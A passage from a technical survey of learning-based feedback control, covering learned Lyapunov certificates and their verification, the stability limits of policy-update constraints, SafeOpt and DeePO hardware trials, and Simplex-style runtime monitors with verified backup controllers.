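For small enough ℓ and ℓ′, they prove that the cost is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) within a distance d of this starting point, and that the best policy lies within d/3 of it. Gradient descent with estimated gradients then stays within d/3 of the best policy with high probability, and the gap between its cost and the best policy's cost shrinks linearly to a chosen ε. To show that the policies stay in this region, the proof bounds their distance to the best policy, whereas the LQR proofs bounded the cost.

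The limits on the nonlinearity are extremely tight. The limit on ℓ is proportional to (1 − ρ₁)⁷, where ρ₁ is the decay rate of the linear part of the loop, so halving 1 − ρ₁ divides the limit by 128.

The conditions are also hard to satisfy together. The start states have to excite φ(x) separately from x, and σ_x, the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of x and φ(x) together, measures how well they do so. For start states of size at most 1, σ_x is at most ℓ², because the size of φ(x) is at most ℓ times the size of x. But the limit on ℓ is proportional to σ_x², so it shrinks at least as fast as ℓ⁴. With the constants from the proof, no ℓ of 1 or less satisfies it, so the theorem as stated gives no usable limit for such start states. It might still work if the size of C were used to measure the nonlinearity instead.

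The simulations, which used random plants with three state variables, three inputs and φ(x) = ℓ·sin(x), are more encouraging. Starting from the recommended policy, the method converged for ℓ up to 4 and failed from 5 upwards. At ℓ = 1 it also converged from a random starting policy. But the test was fairly mild, because Han and colleagues scaled the random matrices so that the spectral radius was usually below 1, and because a sine never exceeds 1, so the nonlinear term alone could not drive the state to infinity.

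### Lyapunov functions learned from samples

For strongly nonlinear plants, many researchers now train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function v. The training program samples states and penalises the network wherever v is not positive or does not fall. Some methods train the controller at the same time.

A perfect score on the samples is not a certificate, because v may still rise somewhere between them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, show how much the type of check matters. They compare three:

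- *Sampled trajectories:* simulate from random states in the claimed region and see whether they return to rest.
- *Counterexample search:* follow gradients through the state space towards states that violate the Lyapunov conditions.
- *Formal verification:* prove that no violation exists anywhere in the region, apart from a small set around rest.

On a cart-pole and a six-state quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, every controller produced by the first training stage alone passed the trajectory test, but none passed the counterexample search. The controllers may well have been stable, though the learned functions did not prove it. A second stage, which retrains both networks on the counterexamples, removed the violations that the search could find.

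Li and colleagues derive their training signal from the value function. They map the total future cost to the range from 0 to 1, so that states with infinite cost get the value 1. A function that satisfies the corresponding equation marks out the region of attraction exactly, by a theorem of Zubov. In a version for the limited motor, tanh(0.01·v) is 0.02 at x = 1 and 0.999 at x = 4.9. They use the learned function to choose training states on both sides of the region's estimated edge, and enlarge the training domain when returning trajectories leave it. Their certified region for the cart-pole was about 330 times larger than the best earlier result in their comparison.

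Trajectory tests still have some value. Li and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with 12 state variables from more than a million random starts, and all of them converged. If the starts were independent, this result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million starts from the same distribution would fail. The test can't rule out a small set of states from which the quadrotor would fail to converge, and a longer search often still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions for this quadrotor.

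### What verifiers have proved so far

A common way to prove the decrease condition is *branch and bound*. The verifier takes a box of states and computes a guaranteed upper bound on the change in v anywhere in the box. If the bound is negative, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again. This refines the grid only where necessary, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

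*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking networks built from *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is linear plus a constant on each of many flat-sided regions. The program lists these regions and checks them in parallel. It only has to check a region's corners to show that v is positive throughout the region. The slope of v is constant within each region, so the only nonlinearity left in the decrease condition comes from the plant and its controller. Any violation goes back into training.

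They also prove that verifying such a function is co-NP-complete. A single bad state refutes a candidate, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can confirm every candidate that has none. Fast verification therefore depends on the problems being easier than the worst case.

| System | States | Neural controller | What the authors proved or tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic on a network (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | No | Lyapunov conditions | 77 s, including training |
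| Two-joint robot arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Yes | Lyapunov conditions | 53 min, including training |
| Cart-pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Yes | Lyapunov conditions and containment | 21 h for verification |
| Quadrotor in a plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Yes | Trajectories can't leave one set | 58 h for verification |
| Quadrotor in space (Li and colleagues) | 12 | Yes | Sampled trajectories only | no formal proof |

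The ten-state epidemic model is the largest system here with verified Lyapunov conditions, though other groups may have certified larger ones. The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty, since the four-state arm took about 40 times as long. The epidemic also dies out without a controller, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a controller's behaviour.

For the six-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified the decrease of v only in a thin shell around the set v ≤ 0.2. A trajectory that starts in the set can't cross the shell, so it stays inside, but this doesn't prove that the quadrotor returns to rest.

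Yarbrough and colleagues say their certificates cover the whole box of states they check. This is reasonable for the epidemic, because infection levels can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The robot arm's box allows angles and angular velocities up to π/8 in either direction, but an arm that is at the edge of its angle range and moving outward leaves the box at once. The decrease condition therefore proves stability for the arm only on sublevel sets of v that fit inside the box.

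Each method also leaves out a region around the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within 0.000001 of it, while Li and colleagues prove only that trajectories enter a small set and stay there. Linear theory can sometimes establish stability in the excluded region. In the levitated-ball example, a solver verified the Lyapunov conditions away from the target height. Stability near that height followed from the linearised closed loop, whose eigenvalues all had real parts of at most −7.48.

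Other recent methods try to make verification cheaper:

- *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It then enlarges the certified region without retraining.
- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up branch and bound with limits on the network's higher derivatives. It was tested in simulation on six systems with disturbances.
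- *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves that neighbouring trajectories approach each other, using guaranteed but looser bounds on the networks.

The size of the state space remains the main obstacle. According to the paper on robust functions, the computation its verifier needs grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also leaves high-dimensional systems to future work.

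### Why a small policy change is not a certificate

The most common reinforcement learning methods for neural controllers have their own safeguard, a limit on how much each update changes the policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the average difference between the old and new probabilities of each action, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does something similar through its objective. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) explains that PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. These limits usually make learning steadier, but a small change in the policy can still make the system unstable.

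One example is the one-variable plant with an unlimited motor, controlled by a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to −kx. At k = 0.22 the closed-loop factor is 0.98, and the noise keeps the state at a typical size of about 5s. Lowering k to 0.192 raises the factor to 1.008, which makes the system unstable. The average divergence between the two policies is 0.0099, so the update is within the limit of 0.01 commonly used for TRPO.

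PPO's clipping would not limit this update either. At a typical state, an action one standard deviation from the old policy's average action has a probability ratio of 0.86 or 1.14, which is within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Both methods measure the change in policy only at states in the training data. If the plant always stays near rest during training, the new policy can act quite differently at large states without any measured change, and the region of attraction can shrink unnoticed. The objective may not prevent this, since both methods normally maximise a discounted reward, which need not favour stability.

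Chang and Gao add a learned Lyapunov function to PPO. Their method uses consecutive states of a trajectory to estimate how the function's value changes, and it penalizes actions that raise that value. It needs no model of the plant, and the Lyapunov function doesn't depend on the reward. The penalty encourages stability but doesn't enforce it.

To check the result, they use a theorem on *almost Lyapunov functions*, which allows v to fall too slowly or rise in small isolated patches. If every patch is small enough, trajectories from a slightly smaller region still end up close to rest. The check samples v on a grid whose spacing depends on a bound on how fast v's rate of change can vary from state to state. That bound depends on the plant, so a method that learns without a model has to assume or estimate it, and PPO's limit on policy change doesn't provide it.

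## Learning on physical systems

On a physical machine, the risk of an update depends on when it takes effect. Engineers can train a controller in simulation and install the finished version, so bad updates during training don't damage the machine. They can also change the gain between trials, so that each trial runs one fixed controller from a known initial state. Or they can let the gain change while the machine operates. With no reset between controllers, the state can grow without bound even if each gain would stabilise the system on its own.

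A controller that stays fixed after training depends mainly on how well the simulator matches the machine. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learned policies can now handle very agile machines, in this case a custom bicycle robot. The robot made more than 15 jumps in a row while following waypoints, and it completed sequences of jumps and flips in more than 20 consecutive trials. If the trials were independent, 20 successes in a row give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 14%. That is impressive for flips, but a road vehicle would need far stronger evidence of a low failure rate.

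### Testing only gains that should be safe

The *SafeOpt* algorithm tunes a controller between trials. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied it to a real robot for the first time. They measured performance as the negative of a cost, so higher values are better.

1. An engineer supplies a stabilising gain, a grid of candidate gains and a performance threshold.
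2. The machine runs one gain for a fixed time, and the program records its performance.
3. A Gaussian process, as in the certified-region method, predicts the performance of every candidate, with an uncertainty.
4. The program counts a candidate as safe if its predicted performance, minus two standard deviations, is at or above the threshold.
5. Among the safe candidates, the program keeps those that could be the best and those whose test could reveal further safe gains. It runs the most uncertain of these next.

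The gains that SafeOpt considers safe form an estimate of a cost sublevel set. SafeOpt can jump to any gain whose predicted performance is high enough, whereas gradient descent has to approach a new gain in small steps. SafeOpt needs no model of the plant, but it relies on an assumption about how quickly performance varies with the gain. If performance varies faster than assumed, the predictions are too high and SafeOpt may run an unstable gain.

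If the statistical model is right, SafeOpt keeps every test above the threshold with high probability and finds the best gain it can reach safely. As in the pendulum experiment, bounds of two standard deviations are too weak for such a guarantee, because over 30 tests the probabilities of falling below the threshold can add up to 68%.

The quadrotor was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and SafeOpt tuned the two gains that control its horizontal position in one direction. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading. In each five-second trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre. The 10,000 candidates included gains certain to cause a crash. In 30 trials, no tested gain performed below the threshold, and the final controller responded faster and more smoothly than the first. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate that an ordinary Bayesian optimiser without a safety rule would have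 begun with an unstable gain.

Their formula, as printed, sets the threshold slightly above the first controller's performance, but the explanation beside it implies that the threshold is slightly below.

The threshold guards against instability only if the trials are long enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that unstable systems typically perform much worse over a sufficiently long time. For a linear plant whose start states cover every direction, the earlier minimum of s·q per step for unstable gains gives the required length. An expected cost of at most c over ℓ steps proves stability if

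ℓ > c / (s·q).

In the one-variable example, a cost limit of 5 needs trials of at least six steps. The rule doesn't apply directly to the quadrotor, which is nonlinear and starts every trial in nearly the same state. An oscillation that doubles every ten seconds would grow by only 41% in a five-second trial.

### Switching between stable controllers

SafeOpt can jump between distant gains because each trial starts afresh. An algorithm that updates a running machine can't. Take a plant with two state variables that each halve at every step, and two inputs that act directly on them (A is half the identity and B is the identity). Two gains lead to these closed loops:

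- Under K_a, x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂.
- Under K_b, x₁ becomes 0.5x₁, and x₂ becomes 2x₁ + 0.5x₂.

Both loops have a spectral radius of 0.5. With Q, R and Σ0 equal to the identity, both gains have a cost of 19.9, so they lie in the same sublevel set at level 20. Yet alternating between them at every step multiplies the state by up to about 4.5 every two steps, or 1,800 in ten steps. The alternating plant in an earlier section had the same problem, but here the plant is constant and the learning algorithm causes the switching. This can't happen with the one-variable plant, because multiplying factors smaller than 1 always gives a smaller factor.

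One remedy is to keep each gain for a while before changing it.

| Steps for which each gain stays in use | Largest growth of the state per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

A cost bound gives a sufficient waiting time for any set of gains. Let κ = c/(s·q). While one gain is in use, xᵀPx falls by at least the fraction 1/κ per step, where P is that gain's cost matrix. At a change of gain, the new cost matrix can make this quantity at most κ times larger. Waiting τ steps is therefore enough if

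κ · (1 − 1/κ)^τ < 1.

This requires 8 steps at κ = 5 and 59 at κ = 20. The 59 steps cover the two gains above, although five steps are enough for them.

Another remedy is to change the gain slowly. The algorithm can update at every step if each update raises xᵀPx by less than a fraction 1/(κ − 1) for every state. This limit is 25% at κ = 5 and about 5% at κ = 20. By contrast, a change from K_a to K_b can raise xᵀPx 16-fold.

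Exact policy iteration passes this test because it never raises xᵀPx for any state, whereas plain gradient descent lowers only its average over start states. Policy iteration loses this advantage when the algorithm has to estimate the plant, since a new estimate can change the gain abruptly. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) makes the same point about solving the Riccati equation afresh for each estimate. Gradient steps have limited length, and the paper uses this limit to bound the mean squared state even if the gains never converge. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) keeps steps small by penalizing large departures from the old policy.

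If a single Lyapunov function decreases under every gain the algorithm may use, the algorithm can safely switch between gains in any order, without waiting between changes or making them slowly. With couplings of 0.5 instead of 2 in the example, both loops shorten the state vector by at least 19% at every step, so its squared length is such a function. With couplings of 2, no shared function exists, because alternating between the loops makes the state grow. Requiring a shared function therefore limits the choice of gains.

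### Learning from operating data

*Data-enabled policy optimisation* (DeePO) updates an LQR gain while the plant runs. *Data-enabled Policy Optimization for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2023) introduced the method for a finite batch of data. The online version described here assumes that the controller can measure the whole state.

1. An existing controller runs the plant while the program adds random noise to the input. The program records inputs and states and computes a first gain from them.
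2. At each sample, the controller applies u = −Kx + e, where e is a small random *probing signal*, and measures the next state.
3. The program adds the new sample to running averages of the products of inputs, states and next states.
4. From these averages, it computes a slope of the LQR cost by solving two Lyapunov equations.
5. It takes one gradient step and uses the new gain for the next sample.

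The probing signal is necessary because data collected under a fixed linear controller are not enough to identify the plant. If the one-variable plant always receives u = −0.5x, the data show only that the state is multiplied by 0.7 at each step. A plant with growth factor 1.2 and input strength 1 fits these data, and so does one with growth factor 1.7 and input strength 2.

DeePO's developers call it a direct method because it never writes down estimates of A and B. The algebra nevertheless reduces each update to

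K − η·W·∇Ĵ(K),

where Ĵ is the cost on the plant that least squares would fit to the same data, and W is a matrix that grows with the strength of the probing signal. Zhao, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Adaptive Control of Grid-Connected Power Converters via Output-Feedback Data-Enabled Policy Optimization*, set η to a constant η₀ divided by the norm of W. They describe this norm as a measure of the signal-to-noise ratio and say that noisy data call for smaller steps.

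The formula doesn't shorten the step when the probing signal is weak if the plant has only one input. With one input, W is a single number that cancels almost exactly, so the gain moves by η₀ times the fitted slope whatever the signal's strength. Weak probing also makes the slope less reliable, so a safe η₀ has to allow for the worst data the program is likely to use.

The theory assumes a linear plant that doesn't change, a stabilising initial gain and data that excite every combination of state and input. Under these and some milder conditions, Zhao and colleagues report that the gain converges to the optimum. The bicycle trial described next relies on *Policy Gradient Adaptive Control for the LQR* (Zhao, Chiuso and Dörfler, 2025) for the result that the state stays bounded during learning if the disturbances are bounded. The slope formula is valid only while the current gain stabilises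 the fitted plant, which the printed algorithm doesn't check.

### DeePO on a bicycle

*An Adaptive Data-Enabled Policy Optimization Approach for Autonomous Bicycle Control* describes what Persson, Zhao and colleagues believe is the first use of DeePO on a real machine. Their riderless bicycle travels at about 8 km/h, too slowly to balance by itself. A fixed inner controller uses a simple model to cancel most of the nonlinear motion and keep the bicycle upright. DeePO adds a correction to the steering command, using two gains that act on the errors in lean angle and lean rate.

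Persson and colleagues made three changes to the method:

- A *forgetting factor* gives older data less weight, so that the gain can follow a changing plant.
- An extra penalty makes the first gain less sensitive to errors in the initial data.
- The controller can keep its gain for several samples while the algorithm continues to learn. They introduced this to filter out noise, but it is also a waiting time of the kind that protects against harmful switching.

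The bicycle rode on a flat concrete floor in a warehouse, and a Raspberry Pi ran the controller 100 times per second. The first gain came from 300 samples, or three seconds of riding. When the gain changed at every sample (about 1,000 updates over the ten seconds plotted) or every 50 samples (about 20 updates), the bicycle followed the desired lean angle and lean rate clearly better than with the inner controller alone. When the gain changed every 100 samples, the errors were considerably larger. The paper reports no falls in these runs, though it was difficult to find a controller that stabilised the bicycle during data collection.

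The trial shows that a cheap computer can update a gain on an unstable machine without losing control of it. It is weaker evidence that the updates caused the improvement, because the baseline had no outer controller and no hardware run kept DeePO's first gain fixed. Persson and colleagues also describe only one baseline run and say they had trouble controlling the initial conditions, so some of the differences may come from how each run began.

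A ten-second run was also too short to test the forgetting factor, because at the value used, a measurement taken 1,000 samples earlier still carries 90% of the weight of a new one.

In simulation, Persson and colleagues also compared DeePO with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network. After 5,000 training episodes, DDPG still followed the reference less closely than DeePO, which started from a single set of 300 samples. They didn't run DDPG on the real bicycle.

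The stability argument treats everything the linear model leaves out as a bounded disturbance. The bound holds as long as the bicycle stays within a fixed range of lean and steering angles. But a falling bicycle leaves that range, so a proof would first have to show that the disturbances are too small to push the bicycle out of it.

### Power converters

A power converter connects a battery, solar panel or wind turbine to the electricity grid. It can start to oscillate when the grid changes, for example when a transmission line trips, and its controller usually has no accurate model of the grid. Zhao and colleagues tested DeePO on this problem in simulation only. The controller can't measure the grid's internal state, so they used a list of recent inputs and measurements instead.

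In the first simulation, a weaker grid connection made the converter oscillate. The program injected noise for 1.5 seconds to collect data and then switched DeePO on, which damped the oscillation. Without DeePO, the oscillation continued. This comparison shows that a controller learned from data can damp the oscillation, but it does not show whether updating that controller helps.

A second simulation, of a wind generator, compared DeePO with a controller whose gain stayed fixed. Both started with the same gain and ran side by side until the settings of another control loop changed. DeePO then updated its gain 200 times per second. Twelve seconds and about 2,400 updates later, a disturbance hit both. DeePO damped the oscillations quickly, and the fixed gain performed worse.

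DeePO also requires little computation. On a laptop processor, each update took about 1 ms, compared with 15 ms for a predictive controller that solves an optimisation problem at every sample. Samples arrived every 5 ms, so the predictive controller would have been too slow on that processor.

Tests closer to real hardware used other methods, and their reports describe controllers that were finished before operation:

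- *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) ran a data-driven predictive controller on a real processor connected to a simulated power stage. It tracked its reference faster than two standard schemes. To save time, the test left out the limits on inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show how the controller handles saturation.
- *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) used two real 3 kVA converters, one of which played the part of the grid. A computer built the predictor offline from 500 samples, and a microcontroller costing about $10 then ran the controller 100 times per second.
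- *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) compressed a trained neural network into a smaller one and ran it on a real three-phase inverter through sudden load changes. It took only microseconds per control cycle and less total time than a conventional controller and a predictive one.

These tests show that learned controllers can run on cheap, fast hardware. They provide no evidence about whether policy updates are safe on a live converter.

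### A monitor and a backup controller

The *Simplex* design allows a system to run an unverified learned controller. A monitor tracks the plant's state and switches to a simpler, verified backup controller before that state becomes dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

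The monitor has to identify the states from which the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup, starting there, keeps the plant within a set of safe states from then on. The monitor must switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable, so it needs a margin for how far the plant can move before the switch takes effect.

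If the one-variable plant has a motor force of at most 1 and the backup uses the gain 0.8, the recoverable states lie between −5 and 5. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes outwards with full force until the backup takes over.

| Worst-case pushes before the backup takes over | Largest state at which the learned controller may stay in control |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
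| 4 | none |

With four such pushes, the backup can take over too late even if the plant starts at rest. A monitor that checks each proposed input before the motor receives it can be less cautious. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this approach, predicting the next state and switching to the backup if that state would be outside the safe region.

A monitor based on accumulated cost can react too late. If the learned controller fails and applies no force, a state starting at x = 1 grows by 20% per step and passes the limit of 5 at the ninth step. The alarm level can't be too low, because a normal recovery also accumulates cost: the backup brings the plant to rest from x = 4 at a total cost of 83.7. An alarm set just above that level sounds only at the ninth step, when the state is 5.16 and the backup can no longer help. A monitor using the one-step prediction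 would have switched to the backup at the eighth step, when the state was 4.30. Cost is useful for comparing controllers after a trial, but a monitor should check the state directly.

Returning control to the learned controller recreates the switching problem, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking* requires the backup to run for a minimum time first. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) also use the period after a failure to retrain the learned controller. They point out that in the traditional design the backup stays in control permanently.

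The hard part is finding the recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching conditions computed in advance are quick to check but become overcautious when the underlying certificates are restrictive. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids verifying the backup in advance by checking its planned behaviour while the system runs. The paper's case studies include collision avoidance between F-16 aircraft, with neural networks that sometimes issue unsafe commands. This runtime check has to finish in time, and it can be wrong if its model is inaccurate.

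### Saturation, delay and sensor faults

Saturation, when a motor reaches its force limit, can corrupt the learning data as well as shrink the region of attraction. Suppose the gain is 2 and the state is 4. The controller commands a force of −8, but the motor delivers −1, so the next state is 3.8. A program that is given the growth factor of 1.2 but records the commanded force would estimate the motor's strength at an eighth of its true value. The best gain for a motor that weak is 3.15, which makes the real plant unstable near rest. The force limit then keeps the state small, but the state swings back and forth without settling. The program should therefore record the force that the motor applied.

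Persson and colleagues cite saturation as one reason disturbances to the bicycle can't grow without bound. Saturation does limit the steering command, but a limited command can't hold up a bicycle that has already leaned too far. The plotted run stayed well below the steering limit of 4 rad/s, so it didn't test this case.

Delay reduces the range of stabilising gains and gives a monitor less time to react. An advantage of SafeOpt is that its trials run on the real machine, so the results include the effect of delays. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it on a quadrotor without a model of the built-in controller or the time delays. But if a later software change adds delay, the earlier results no longer apply.

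A faulty sensor can give wrong readings to the controller, the learning algorithm and the monitor at once. If the sensor in the one-variable example starts to read half the true state, a gain of 0.317 acts like one of 0.159, and the loop becomes unstable. The recorded state penalty is only a quarter of its true value, so the recorded cost rises later than it should. A monitor that uses the same sensor would read a state of 6 as 3 and leave the learned controller running. The monitor needs a second sensor, or a check that successive readings agree with the known motion of the plant.

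### Approving an update

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the Simplex design as separating a learned controller's capability from its authority over the plant. The design's safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, and assumes nothing about the learned controller's quality. Engineers therefore don't have to verify that argument again after an update that affects only the learned controller, whether the update changes one gain or replaces a whole neural network.

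Changes to anything other than the learned controller can invalidate the switching margin. A heavier payload changes the recoverable states, a slower processor lengthens the delay before the backup takes over, and a new sensor changes the measurement error. Engineers would have to recompute the margin in each case, and also if learning altered the backup or the estimate of the recoverable states.

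An update can pass the safety check and still not be worth installing. It could trigger the backup so often that the machine hardly does its job, so engineers also have to test its performance and be able to restore the previous version.
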